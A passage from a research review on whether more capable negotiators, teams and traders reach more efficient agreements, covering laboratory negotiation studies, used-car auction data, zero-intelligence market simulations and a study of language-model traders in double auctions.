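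But structure can't be the whole explanation. Schlegel and colleagues point out that a 2008 study by Hillary Elfenbein and colleagues used structured tasks similar to theirs and still found a positive link. Its students negotiated several times with different partners, which may have given the more able ones time to learn what works, as high scorers did at Warwick. The choice of test may also matter, because the GMAT covers skills that the Swiss reasoning test did not, such as interpreting graphs and writing analytically.

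### What able negotiators might do differently

Smithey Fulmer and Barry expected able negotiators to learn more quickly what the other side wants, choose tactics that suit the situation and judge offers with less bias. For example, able negotiators would be less likely to assume that the parties' interests are directly opposed. According to Schlegel and colleagues, Smithey Fulmer and Barry expected ability to matter most in complex negotiations where people have to adapt quickly.

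The evidence on gathering information is indirect. Able developers in the mall negotiation may have understood the store's needs better, which would explain why the store got better deals, but Barry and Friedman did not analyze what the negotiators said to each other. Schlegel and colleagues filmed their negotiations, but they compared test scores with final points and with the negotiators' ratings of each other, and did not examine how anyone obtained information.

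Barry and Friedman tested anchoring, the only bias in judgment that these studies measured directly. In price bargaining, an extreme opening offer can act as an anchor, pulling the other side's counteroffer towards it. Students with higher GMAT scores were no less prone to this, while extraverted and agreeable students were somewhat more prone.

The evidence on tactics is more encouraging, but it comes from a written test. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities in Conflict Management* (2025) examined how well people matched their way of handling a conflict to the situation. A measure of mental ability was the best predictor of their scores in two of four samples (standardized effects of 0.49 and 0.28), while personality traits were better predictors in the other two. Some of the link with mental ability may arise because choosing the right response on paper is much more like taking an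 intelligence test than negotiating live is.

### The same person with different partners

A single negotiation can't show whether someone is good at negotiating or just had an easy opponent. In a round-robin study, each member of a small group negotiates with every other member. The researchers attribute Ana's success to Ana if she does well against everyone, and to the pairing if she does unusually well only against Ben.

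In 2008, Elfenbein and colleagues studied nearly 150 MBA students in groups of four or five. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* reports that consistent differences between people accounted for 46% of the variation in their scores. The scores covered both creating and claiming value, so this figure doesn't measure joint gains alone.

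A later experiment found a larger role for the pairing. People change as they gain experience, so Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, used twins as stand-ins for each other. WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018) describes how they recruited 124 pairs at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, and had them bargain over fictional furniture in two tents. While Ana negotiated with Ben in one tent, Ana's twin negotiated with Ben's twin in the other. The pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. Individual differences mattered more than twice as much as the pairing for how people felt about the negotiation. But the task was distributive, so the economic results measure who got the better price rather than how much value the pair created.

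*Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft, 2023) looked at behavior instead of results. In groups of four, people behaved much the same way with each partner and, to a lesser extent, drew similar behavior from different partners. Negotiators therefore seem to have lasting styles, but mental ability is probably only a small part of what makes some of them better. Even a correlation of 0.30 between ability and a negotiator's results would account for only 9% of the variation, compared with the 46% due to consistent differences among the MBA students. Some of the rest may come from temperament. In Sharma's dissertation, assertiveness and compassion both predicted negotiation effectiveness after accounting for cognitive ability.

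## Do experienced professionals reach better deals than novices?

If mental ability accounts for only a small part of negotiating skill, practice may account for more. But professionals differ from novices in more than practice. A car dealer with twenty years in the trade also knows what cars sell for and has a reputation that other dealers respond to, and many dealers who bargained badly will have left the business. If professionals reach better deals, any of these differences could be the reason, so the result would be weak evidence about intelligence. Finding that professionals still waste a lot of the possible gains would be more informative, because practice and knowledge of the trade ought to prevent that.

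Experimenters can remove some of the professionals' advantages by using a novel task, where knowing a particular trade is little help. *Experts, amateurs, and refrigerators* (Neale and Northcraft, 1986) compared expert and amateur negotiators in such a task. Experts still bring their general bargaining habits to it, however. Other researchers have studied practice more directly by having novices negotiate more than once.

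### Assuming the other side wants the opposite

Roger Fisher and William Ury tell a story about two sisters who quarrel over an orange and cut it in half. One squeezes her half for juice, and the other uses the peel from hers in a cake. Each could have had twice as much of what she wanted.

The sisters' mistake is common. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that most negotiators start out expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Suppose Ana values issue X at 100 and issue Y at 40, and assumes that Ben does too, when his values are the reverse. She thinks a deal that gives her X and him Y would be worth only 40 to him, so she expects him to refuse and never proposes it. She believes every possible deal is worth 140 in total, so they can only decide how to divide that amount.

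Thompson and Hastie call this the fixed-sum error. They distinguish it from the incompatibility error, in which negotiators fail to notice that they want the same thing. The two errors appear to be unrelated, so a negotiator who has learned to look for trades may still overlook a shared interest.

Negotiators correct some of these mistakes as they talk. Most of the learning happened in the first few minutes, and people who understood the other side's interests early earned more than those who understood them later. But a substantial number never realized that some of their interests were fully compatible with the other side's, and agreed to terms that were worse for both.

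Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that people often settle for an option when both sides would prefer another available one. The AI agents in *Mind or Message?* usually did this too. This loss is strange because neither side has to give anything up to avoid it. Thompson and Hrebec also report that people sometimes settle for the worse option even when they know that their interests are compatible. Perhaps some of them hide what they want so that they can "concede" it later in return for something else.

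### What negotiators learn from practice

Thompson (1990), in *The Influence of Experience on Negotiation Performance*, found that negotiators who had practiced on tasks with room for trades across issues got better at finding such trades, and could use the skill in a different negotiation. They improved much less at recognizing shared interests. Neither practice on other kinds of task nor knowing the other party improved performance.

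A likely reason is that negotiators get little feedback when they miss a shared interest. If a recruiter and a candidate both want a June start but agree on August, each may believe the other insisted on August, and they could repeat the mistake for years. A missed trade is easier to discover because one side may complain that an issue matters a great deal to them.

Even the evidence on trades is mixed. *Effects of Experience and Advice on Process and Performance in Negotiations* (Steinel, Abele and De Dreu, 2007) reviews several experiments in which joint gains rose as people negotiated repeatedly. But when Leigh Thompson and Terri DeHarpport changed the task from round to round, people improved only if they received feedback on their performance. In another experiment, students rarely abandoned their belief that interests were opposed even after seeing the other side's full points sheet,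 so hidden information can't explain why the belief persisted.

Steinel and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 68 pairs of students in Erlangen. The students negotiated over a labor contract or the sale of an old building. Both negotiations had two distributive issues and two that the pair could trade. A pair that split every issue evenly scored 5,600 points in total, while a pair that traded fully scored 8,000.

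Some pairs negotiated twice with no help. Others negotiated once, after reading three tips: don't assume that the other person's gain is your loss, ask what matters most to them, and tell them what matters most to you. A third group read the tips between two negotiations. The last column shows how much each group gained from trading in its final negotiation, out of a possible 2,400 points.

| Group | First total | Final total | Gain from trading captured |
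|---|---|---|---|
| Experience only | 6,200 | 6,550 | 40% |
| Advice only (one negotiation) | 6,590 | 6,590 | 41% |
| Experience, then advice | 6,250 | 7,250 | 69% |

Pairs with both experience and advice did clearly better than the other two groups. They also lost less to delay, because they finished in under six minutes on average, compared with more than nine in the other groups. They argued less, asked more questions, and understood each other's priorities more accurately.

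Steinel and colleagues conclude that neither experience nor advice is enough alone, but their evidence about experience is weaker than this suggests. Pairs with experience alone improved by 350 points, with a margin of error of about 600 points either way, so the true effect could be a small loss or a gain of more than 900. The difference between their improvement and that of the advised pairs was only marginally significant. Their experience was also just one negotiation of at most 15 minutes, which is a poor proxy for a professional's career.

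The result for advice alone is more surprising, because the tips come close to stating the solution. Among pairs who read them before their first negotiation, 90% exchanged some information about their interests, compared with 48% of pairs who had not yet read them. Yet their totals were not significantly higher, evidently because they didn't know how to use the information. Steinel and colleagues suggest that people understand advice better when they can compare it with a negotiation they remember. More able negotiators might need less of this preparation, but the experiment didn't measure ability.

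### Learning by comparing cases

Recalling a relevant past negotiation is difficult. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) report in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people mostly recall past situations that resemble the current one on the surface, such as in their characters or setting. A manager who once accepted a later delivery date for trucks in exchange for a lower price may not think of that trade when negotiating an office lease, even though the same kind of trade would work.

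One remedy is to have people compare two cases and work out what they have in common, such as a contingent contract, in which the terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 1999), business students who compared two cases were nearly three times more likely to use the strategy in their own negotiation than students who received the same cases separately.

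The students who studied the cases separately had read the same material, so the difference came from how they studied it. *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, 2003) later found that analyzing the cases one at a time was no better than having no training. In *Learning and transfer* (Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson), more novices applied the principle to a new problem when they had more help comparing cases.

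These experiments measured how often people used the strategy they had been studying, not joint gains. Janice Nadler, Leigh Thompson and Leaf Van Boven measured joint gains in an experiment that Steinel and colleagues describe. Pairs negotiated an employment contract and later a different deal. Pairs who read two short accounts of successful trades between the negotiations, or watched a video of a fully efficient negotiation, achieved higher joint gains the second time. Pairs who received no training did not improve significantly.

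Professionals who negotiate one deal after another are in much the same position as the students who read the cases one at a time. They may therefore become very good at a familiar kind of deal without learning a principle that would help in an unfamiliar one. Intelligence could matter, since recognizing that two situations have the same structure is close to what Raven's puzzles test. None of these studies tested whether people with higher scores needed less help comparing the cases.

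### Used-car dealers

About 15 million used cars pass through wholesale auction houses in the United States each year. The buyers are used-car dealers, and the sellers are other dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies. All of them bargain as part of their work, with real money at stake.

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) studied about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six of these auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The seller sets a secret minimum price, and dealers bid against each other. If the highest bid is below the minimum, the auction house phones the seller, who can accept the bid, walk away or make a counteroffer. The house phones the highest bidder with any counteroffer, and the calls continue until someone accepts or gives up. Two or three hours usually pass between calls.

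To measure waste, Larsen needed to know what each car was worth to both the buyer and the seller, which people don't normally reveal in real negotiations. Larsen and his co-authors have also released records of millions of offers and counteroffers on eBay, but these records don't show whether a failed negotiation could have succeeded. A seller who gets better prices with experience may only be taking a larger share of the gains from the deal.

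The auctions provide a way around this. A dealer should keep bidding until the price reaches what the car is worth to them, so auction prices show how buyers' values are distributed. Sellers' responses reveal less, so Larsen's estimates are ranges. A seller who accepts a bid must value the car at no more than that amount, and one who walks away must value it at no less, but one who makes a counteroffer could value it at more or less than the bid. For example, when the bid is $1,000 below the amount predicted from a car's features, sellers' responses imply that between 56% and 80% of them value the car at less than the bid.

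| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by large institutions |
|---|---|---|
| First-best surplus captured | 77–83% | 80–88% |
| Average loss per negotiation | $422–1,139 | $223–834 |
| Negotiations that failed although both sides could have gained | 17.2–22.5% | 19.9–23.5% |
| Share of all failures that were avoidable in this sense | 49–64% | 58–69% |

About 35% of negotiations failed, and in roughly half or more of those, a deal would have helped both sides. Larsen (2019) points out in *The losses from failed negotiations* that the lost surplus is large compared with the $300 or so that buyer and seller pay the auction house in fees. For comparison, he cites a study of ransom negotiations with Mediterranean pirates that found a loss of 14%.

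The assumption of opposed interests can't explain these losses, because the parties are negotiating only over price and their interests really are opposed. They lose surplus mainly by failing to agree. Students rarely fail to agree in the laboratory, and nearly all the pairs in Barry and Friedman's price negotiation reached a deal. But the students had nothing else to sell and no other buyer to wait for, whereas a car dealer can bring the car back another day, so this doesn't mean that students are better bargainers than dealers.

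This also makes the loss harder to interpret. Larsen doesn't explicitly model what happens after a negotiation fails, so some of the value that one pair loses may be recovered when the seller finds another buyer. He also assumes that what a car is worth to a dealer depends mainly on the dealer's own customers and stock. If buyers were instead worried about hidden faults, some of them may have been right to walk away. Larsen thinks this is a small problem, because auction houses require sellers to disclose information and the sellers hadn't driven the cars themselves.

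### Skill or hidden information?

Neither side knows what the car is worth to the other, so a buyer has reason to understate its value to them and a seller has reason to overstate it. A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that under these conditions no set of bargaining rules can capture every worthwhile trade. If that limit explained the dealers' losses, better bargainers could not reduce them.

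Larsen therefore calculated how much surplus would be lost under the best rules that the theorem allows. For cars sold by dealers, the loss would be only $9–59 per negotiation, at most about 14% of the actual loss. The worthwhile trades that failed under these rules would mainly be those in which the buyer valued the car only slightly more than the seller did. The dealers were losing much more valuable trades.

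The rest of the loss isn't necessarily due to lack of skill. The ideal rules require the designer to know how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed, and the traders to understand that reporting their own values honestly is in their interest. No auction house works this way. Larsen suggests that haggling by alternating offers may be wasteful even when people do it well, or that dealers may be stuck in a wasteful equilibrium. He adds that all of these explanations stem from hidden information, since many of the obstacles might disappear if both sides knew each other's values. So hidden information makes the waste possible, but the amount seems to depend mostly on the rules and how people use them.

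The dealers owe much of their efficiency to the auction held before bargaining, which pairs each seller with a keen buyer. When Larsen simulated sellers bargaining with a randomly chosen dealer instead of the highest bidder, the loss rose to 39–45% of first-best surplus.

The haggling is brief. Larsen's counts for cars that dealers were selling imply that about 94% of failed negotiations ended before the buyer made a second offer. In some cases the auctioneer rejected the bid on behalf of an absent seller because the two prices were too far apart. But many dealers apparently gave up after one exchange of numbers, without learning much about what the other side would accept. Laboratory results that Larsen cites suggest that this lack of communication matters. People who can communicate sometimes capture more surplus than the theoretical limit allows, perhaps because they are more honest with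 each other than the theory assumes. At the auctions, buyer and seller mostly communicate through a third party, and the seller generally doesn't know who the buyer is.

The best evidence that skill matters comes from mediators. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang studied tens of thousands of wholesale used-car negotiations, using data that identify the employee who mediated each one by phone. High-performing mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than low performers. That is a big difference, since closing every worthwhile deal in Larsen's main sample would raise the success rate by only 27–35%. Some negotiations ought to fail, so a higher closing rate is not always better. But the effective mediators probably weren't talking dealers into bad deals, because they helped people agree faster and did not push parties who disagreed to keep negotiating.

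This evidence is about the skill of someone who doesn't profit from either side's share. Larsen did not compare experienced dealers with inexperienced ones, so there is no comparable evidence about the dealers themselves. *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* (Larsen and Zhang, 2021) found that dealers buying from large sellers had about as much bargaining power as the sellers on average, but that result is about how the two sides split the gains, not how efficient their agreements were.

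Seeking a larger share can also lead skilled negotiators either toward or away from efficient agreements. Larsen calculates what would happen if the seller could name one final price and the buyer had to take it or leave it. This simple change would recover most of the lost surplus, bringing the total close to what the best possible rules would achieve. But the average buyer's gain would fall from about $830 to between $474 and $649, so buyers have good reason to prefer the less efficient bargaining they have now, and the auction house needs them to keep coming.

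## Do teams reach better deals than individuals?

Organizations usually send several people to a complicated negotiation, expecting them to get a better deal than one person would. Comparing teams with individuals is another way to test whether more capable negotiators reach more efficient agreements. A team is in some ways more capable than a typical member alone, because its members know more between them and can correct each other's mistakes. Experimenters can also assign people to teams at random, which they can't do with intelligence or twenty years of experience in the car trade. If randomly formed teams reach better deals, differences in schooling or patience are unlikely to be the reason.

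Teams are an imperfect stand-in for more intelligent agents. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews evidence that groups tend to repeat what most members already know and neglect facts that only a few have. In one experiment, discussion reduced overconfidence by 24%, but in another, groups were more inclined than individuals to keep putting money into a failing project. Joining a team also changes people's motives, because teammates watch each other and share responsibility.

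### One team may be enough

Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, compared negotiations between two teams, between a team and an individual, and between two individuals. Joint gains were higher when at least one side was a team. Teams found more trades across issues. They also found more shared interests, which individuals barely learn to notice with practice. When a team was present, the two sides exchanged more information and judged each other's interests more accurately.

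The results didn't support the belief, shared by teams and individuals, that a team would have the advantage over an individual opponent. Since the total was higher with a team present, the individual presumably got part of the increase, much as the store benefited from an able developer in the shopping mall negotiation. Meeting in private didn't help the teams. Teams of friends judged the other side less accurately than teams of people who weren't friends, and reached fewer integrative agreements.

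A team could improve a deal without anyone reasoning better, because one more person might think of a useful trade. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of spotting a trade, and everyone sees its merit once somebody mentions it. Two individuals negotiating with each other would then find the trade 51% of the time, a two-person team negotiating with an individual would find it 66% of the time, and two such teams would find it 76% of the time. Most of the improvement comes from adding the first teammate.

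Hüffmeier, Zerres and colleagues (2019), in *Strong or Weak Synergy?*, found something close to this in three negotiations. They traced the teams' advantage to one person asking questions about the other side's interests. They also compared teams with the best performer among an equal number of people negotiating separately, and estimated odds of up to four to one against teams having done better than these individuals. In most analyses, individuals achieved similar economic results to teams and better relationships with the other side.

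Trif, Curseu and Fodor also found in *Individual Versus Group Negotiation in Multiparty Systems* that the best individual negotiators generally outperformed groups, even though the groups should have benefited from practice because the participants had already negotiated alone.

A team therefore seems to perform at most about as well as its best member would alone. Using a team still helps a company that doesn't know in advance who its best negotiator is. But this limit makes the team results weaker evidence about agents more capable than any individual. Asking questions can't be the whole explanation either, since advice alone led students in Steinel and colleagues' study to share more information without clearly improving their deals.

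### A catering business in two countries

The team advantage also doesn't appear everywhere. Gelfand, Brett and colleagues (2013), in *Toward a Culture-by-Context Perspective on Negotiation*, had American and Taiwanese students negotiate as individuals or in opposing teams of two. A chef and an entrepreneur were setting up a catering business and had to agree on premises, a van, kitchen equipment and how much capital each would invest. The points sheets imply these totals for some of the possible deals:

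| Deal | Chef | Entrepreneur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle option on every issue | 95 | 95 | 190 |
| Chef's choice of premises, entrepreneur's choice of van, capital split evenly | 135 | 135 | 270 |
| Entrepreneur's choice of premises and van, entrepreneur invests most of the capital | 140 | 170 | 310 |

All three deals include the equipment option that is best for both sides. Trading premises for the van is the obvious improvement on compromising on every issue, but the last deal is better still for both sides. To find it, negotiators have to notice that an even split of the capital is worth 40 points in total, while either extreme is worth 90, even though Gelfand and colleagues describe capital as the distributive issue.

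Each agreement's score is based on the alternative packages that both sides would have preferred and those that both would have liked less. A score of 0.90 means that nine-tenths of these packages were worse for both sides. The score doesn't measure how many points the better packages would have added.

In the first experiment, Taiwanese teams averaged 0.64 and Taiwanese individuals 0.90. This difference is large, but it comes from six agreements between teams and nine between individuals. Half of the Taiwanese negotiations ended in impasse, compared with 7% of the American ones, and the scores exclude impasses. American teams averaged 0.86 and American individuals 0.75, but this difference was not significant.

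Gelfand and colleagues suspected that the Taiwanese students had failed to agree because they didn't know what counted as an acceptable deal, so in the second experiment they told all 244 students to accept no fewer than 100 points. Only one negotiation failed, and average scores rose to 0.98 in the United States and 0.91 in Taiwan. The new minimum may have caused some of that rise, because it ruled out compromising on every issue, which gives each side only 95 points. Taiwanese teams again did worse than Taiwanese individuals.

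The proposed explanation is that people follow whatever norm is strongest when their teammates are watching. In the United States that norm is self-interest, which encourages teams to aim high, while in Taiwan it is harmony, which leads teams to settle too early. The students' answers to a questionnaire about harmony somewhat support this, but the estimated effect is barely distinguishable from zero.

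Friendship could also be part of the explanation. The Taiwanese students knew each other much better than the Americans did, and Thompson and colleagues had found that teams of friends reached fewer integrative agreements. Gelfand and colleagues report that adjusting for closeness didn't change their results. But the two samples overlapped so little in closeness that a statistical adjustment can't easily separate friendship from nationality.

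American teams did not significantly outperform American individuals in either experiment. Gelfand and colleagues suggest that four issues may be too few for a team's extra capacity to matter, since earlier studies typically used eight. The second experiment also left almost no room for improvement, as American individuals already scored 0.97. The first left more room, and teams scored 0.11 higher, but that result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.1 to a gain of about 0.3. The American results therefore fail to confirm Thompson and colleagues' findings but don't contradict them.

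### Keeping the deal

The participants in these negotiations could not break their agreements. When participants can, groups behave worse than individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) pooled 130 comparisons from situations that give people reasons both to cooperate and to compete, and found that groups were generally more competitive towards each other than individuals were.

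Wildschut and colleagues attribute the difference to greater fear and greed in groups. Groups defect out of greed, to take advantage of a cooperative opponent, or out of fear that the opponent will defect. Kugler and colleagues add that a group gives its members anonymity, since outsiders can't tell who proposed the selfish choice.

They also describe an experiment that separated fear from greed. In the stag hunt, only fear gives a player reason to abandon the best outcome. In the game of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst result for both players, only greed gives a player reason to defect. Groups were more competitive than individuals in both games, by a similar margin. The gap was significantly larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where both motives apply. It also grew much larger when the two sides could talk freely before choosing, because conversation makes individuals much more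 cooperative, while groups put less trust in what another group tells them. Since negotiation consists largely of talk, this result is discouraging for teams.

*Individual and Group Decisions in the Centipede Game* (Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer, 2002) compared individuals with groups of three in the game where the total grows until someone stops. Neither followed backward induction completely, but groups stopped significantly earlier. With the payoffs from the chess tournaments, stopping one decision earlier would halve the total.

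In another version the total stayed constant, so stopping early wasted nothing, and groups again stopped earlier than individuals. According to Kugler and colleagues, the groups in this version were less altruistic and made fewer reasoning errors. Either difference could explain why groups stopped sooner in the game with the growing total, as could a stronger expectation that the other side was about to stop.

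Morgan and Tindale (2002), in *Group vs Individual Performance in Mixed-Motive Situations*, tested bargaining and trust in the same experiment. Participants negotiated as groups of three, as individuals, or as a group against an individual. Each side could then keep the agreement or defect, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Groups earned more points than individuals in the bargaining, and Gelfand and colleagues report that having a group on just one side was again enough to produce this advantage. But groups also defected more often than individuals afterward, even when the bargaining task was a cooperative version.

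Kugler and colleagues report that when a single member wanted to defect, the whole group defected more than half the time. This alone could make groups less reliable than individuals. Suppose that one person in five wants to defect, and that in groups of three, a lone defector persuades the others half the time and a majority always gets its way. About 30% of groups then defect, compared with 20% of individuals. Two individuals both keep their agreement 64% of the time, while two groups do so only about 50% of the time. If a broken agreement is worth nothing, the groups' agreements would have to be worth about 29% more than the individuals' to make up for this.

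### Better reasoning or less trust?

*When are Teams an Asset in Negotiations* (Cohen and Thompson, 2011) reconciles these findings by distinguishing between tasks. Teams do better when there are several issues and each side has information the other lacks, because teams are better at solving problems. They do worse in prisoner's dilemmas and disputes because they are more selfish, less trusting and less trusted. In disputes, they are more likely than individuals to end up in costly legal action.

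Morgan and Tindale's results fit this account well, since their groups did better at one task and worse at the other. Kugler and colleagues describe an experiment on a shared resource that also fits. Groups planned further ahead than individuals when they had the resource to themselves, but competed harder when several users could draw on it.

In some other studies, though, teams did better than individuals. In *Team Negotiation Across Cultures* (2005), an earlier paper by Gelfand and colleagues, Taiwanese teams did better economically in a dispute than Taiwanese individuals, while American teams had no advantage. Kugler and colleagues describe a study of six coordination games in which teams coordinated much more efficiently than individuals and earned more. Coordination requires some confidence in what the other side will do, so teams evidently don't always distrust each other enough to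 lose the gains from it.

The evidence that added reasoning hurts when people have to trust each other is weaker than the evidence that it helps them find a deal. Groups defect more than individuals in a prisoner's dilemma, but this doesn't show that a single, more intelligent agent would be less trustworthy. Seeing that defection pays takes very little reasoning, and anonymity or loyalty to teammates could make a group defect even if it reasoned no better than an individual. At Warwick, where people chose alone, higher scorers cooperated more than lower scorers when another round was likely.

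Groups seem to reason better about their opponents in some games. In the contest to guess a fraction of the average number, groups and individuals choose similar numbers in the first round, but groups then move towards the equilibrium faster. In another game that Kugler and colleagues describe, groups, unlike individuals, applied what they had learned to a related situation. Novice negotiators struggled with this kind of transfer unless they compared cases. Most of the studies in the review by Kugler and colleagues found groups both more rational and more selfish than individuals, so it is hard to tell which difference costs the parties money.

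A team's reluctance to agree can also be useful when no available deal is worth making. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* reports two experiments on a property sale in which both sides' best choice was to walk away. Teams of two or three did so significantly more often than individuals. Adding a teammate helped most on the side that had the greater need to judge accurately whether the parties' interests were compatible, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from better judgment rather than general suspicion. A study that counted every impasse as a failure would have scored these teams as worse negotiators than the individuals.

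## Do markets work better when traders are smarter?

A team may reach a better deal because an extra person can notice a trade the others miss, but in a market with many buyers and sellers, the traders may not have to notice anything. Two economists built a market in which programs that bid at random captured nearly all the available surplus. Of all the experiments on people or programs, this may be the hardest to reconcile with the idea that efficient agreements require intelligence.

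### Bidding at random

The market is a double auction. Buyers announce bids and sellers announce asking prices whenever they like, everyone sees the best of each, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an asking price. Most large exchanges use some version of this. As Gjerstad and Shachat recount in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Edward Chamberlin had people haggle in pairs in the 1940s, and they captured only a fraction of the surplus. In 1962 Vernon Smith put people in a double auction instead, and they captured nearly all of the surplus even though they knew only their own values or costs.

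Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that named random prices from 1 to 200. The programs did not remember, learn or try to make money. One version could trade at a loss. In the other, buyers never bid more than the good was worth to them, and sellers never asked for less than their cost.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that the unconstrained programs captured 90% of the surplus or less. The constrained programs captured close to 99%, about the same as business students trading in the same markets. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for the bug they thought must have caused the high score of the constrained programs. They found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

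A small example shows why it happens. Three buyers each want one unit of a good and three sellers each have one to sell.

| Pair | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Gain if they trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 7 | −2 |

The surplus is largest, at 12, if the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers, in either combination, and the third pair doesn't trade. Any single price between 5 and 7 would produce this outcome. If the programs can trade at a loss, all six will eventually trade. The surplus is then the buyers' total of 23 minus the sellers' total of 13, which is 10, or 83% of the maximum.

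With the no-loss rule, the market can still end up at 10. The third buyer might buy from one of the cheaper sellers, leaving another buyer to trade with the third seller. But the rule makes this unlikely. Suppose the best asking price is 4. The first buyer bids at random between 0 and 10, so he meets that price 60% of the time. The second buyer meets it 50% of the time and the third only 20%. The buyers who value the good most therefore tend to buy first, even though they don't know that they value it most. Once they have bought from the two cheaper sellers, the third pair can't trade without a loss, and the market stops at 12.

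More outsiders like the third pair create more chances for such mistakes. In a simplified model with one worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of outsiders, Sunder puts the lowest expected efficiency at about 80%.

Intelligence can add very little in this kind of market, because random bidding leaves only about 1% of the surplus to gain. So when intelligent traders reach an efficient outcome in a well-designed market, the market's design may be the main reason. More intelligent agents could still reach more efficient agreements on average in other settings. Larsen's car dealers, who haggled over the phone after an auction, captured 77–83% of first-best surplus, which left much more for a better bargainer to gain.

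### The intelligence that random traders need

Gode and Sunder treat the no-loss rule as part of the market because an exchange can stop people from spending money they don't have. Gjerstad and Shachat object that no exchange can stop a buyer with $20 from paying $15 for something worth $10 to her, because it doesn't know what the thing is worth to her. The trader has to refuse a losing trade herself. They are right, and the difference between the two kinds of program shows that refusing such trades matters. But it takes very little intelligence, and most people can do it without high test scores.

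Their other objection is that random traders' prices don't settle near the level where supply equals demand, as human traders' prices do. Gjerstad and Shachat find that prices vary about five times as much within a trading period with random traders as with humans. A program that learns from past offers which prices others will accept reduces the variation to the human level. In the example, a first buyer who pays 9 instead of 6 gives the seller an extra 3, but the total surplus is still 12. Learning here makes prices steadier and the division of the surplus more predictable, but adds almost nothing to the surplus.

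The 99% figure also depends on details of the auction. In Gode and Sunder's version, every trade cancels all outstanding offers, so a program that made an offer with no chance of acceptance soon draws another at random. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that without these repeated draws, the no-loss rule is not enough to make the market efficient. Learning then raises efficiency sharply, whereas it lowers efficiency slightly when draws are repeated. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* also traces the original result to a previously unnoticed assumption about the market's rules. Ladley finds that efficiency drops when random traders trade in several linked markets at once, and that their prices no longer resemble those of human traders when supply and demand are lopsided.

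So traders have to do more for themselves when the market's rules do less for them. This fits quite well with the claim that more intelligent agents reach more efficient agreements on average. But *Trading Restrictions, Price Dynamics and Allocative Efficiency* reports simulated double auctions in which smart trading programs did not necessarily improve the outcome, and restricting what they could do raised efficiency.

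### Holding out for another cent

A recent experiment with language models shows how clever traders could do worse. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) recreated Smith's auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all copies of the same model. Buyers' values and sellers' costs ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, so six trades at around $2 would capture the whole surplus. The table averages ten runs of five rounds each.

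| Model | Trades per round | Surplus captured, all rounds | Surplus captured, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.8 | 87% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3 | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 53% | 67% |

The least capable of the three models did best. Traders usually improved on the best offer by one cent, which protects their profit but delays the trade. GPT-5.4 traders mostly waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price had almost closed, while Gemini traders accepted a gap of about 50 cents. Nearly 40% of the improvements made by GPT-5.4 mini's buyers were above 25 cents.

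Closing a one-dollar gap one cent at a time takes 100 offers, and each round allowed only 300 turns for all 22 traders. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4 would probably have captured more surplus in a longer round, but they consider slowness a failing in itself. The size of the loss depends on how harmful waiting is, as with the delays that Liang and Xu measured. But any extra cents a trader gained would have come from the other side, and traders lost whole deals by holding out for them.

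Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size. Only two of the models come from the same company, and a single comparison can't separate capability from other differences between the two models. The comparison does show that a more capable model can be a worse trader in a market where random bidding works well, at least when there is a time limit.

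### A share that everyone can value

People do much worse in another of Smith's markets. In 1988 he, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams had people trade a share that pays a random dividend, with odds known to everyone, at the end of each period. The version in *Cognitive Bubbles* (Bosch-Rosa, Meissner and Bosch-Domènech, 2015) has 15 periods and an average dividend of 12 units of play money, and the share is worthless at the end. The share is therefore worth 15 × 12 = 180 at the start, 168 after the first dividend, and 12 just before the last.

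Prices rarely follow this path. They typically start below the share's value, climb far above that value as it falls, and crash shortly before trading ends. Hundreds of these markets have produced similar bubbles. Smith had expected people to trade at the obvious value. In a later interview, he said that they get caught up in "self-reinforcing expectations of rising prices".

Suppose Ana pays 150 in the eighth period, when the share has eight dividends left and is worth 96. She may not understand that its value is falling. Or she may understand this and expect to collect a dividend of about 12 and then sell to Ben for more than 138. In that case, much like a player who continues in the centipede game, she knows how it has to end but bets that it won't end yet. More intelligent traders should be less confused, but they may be no less willing to bet on other people's confusion.

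To test this, Bosch-Rosa and colleagues gave 352 people in Berlin the Cognitive Reflection Test, two number-guessing contests (one against other people and one against themselves) and a race to 60 against a computer. They then invited people from the top 30% and the bottom 30% to trade in separate markets of seven traders each.

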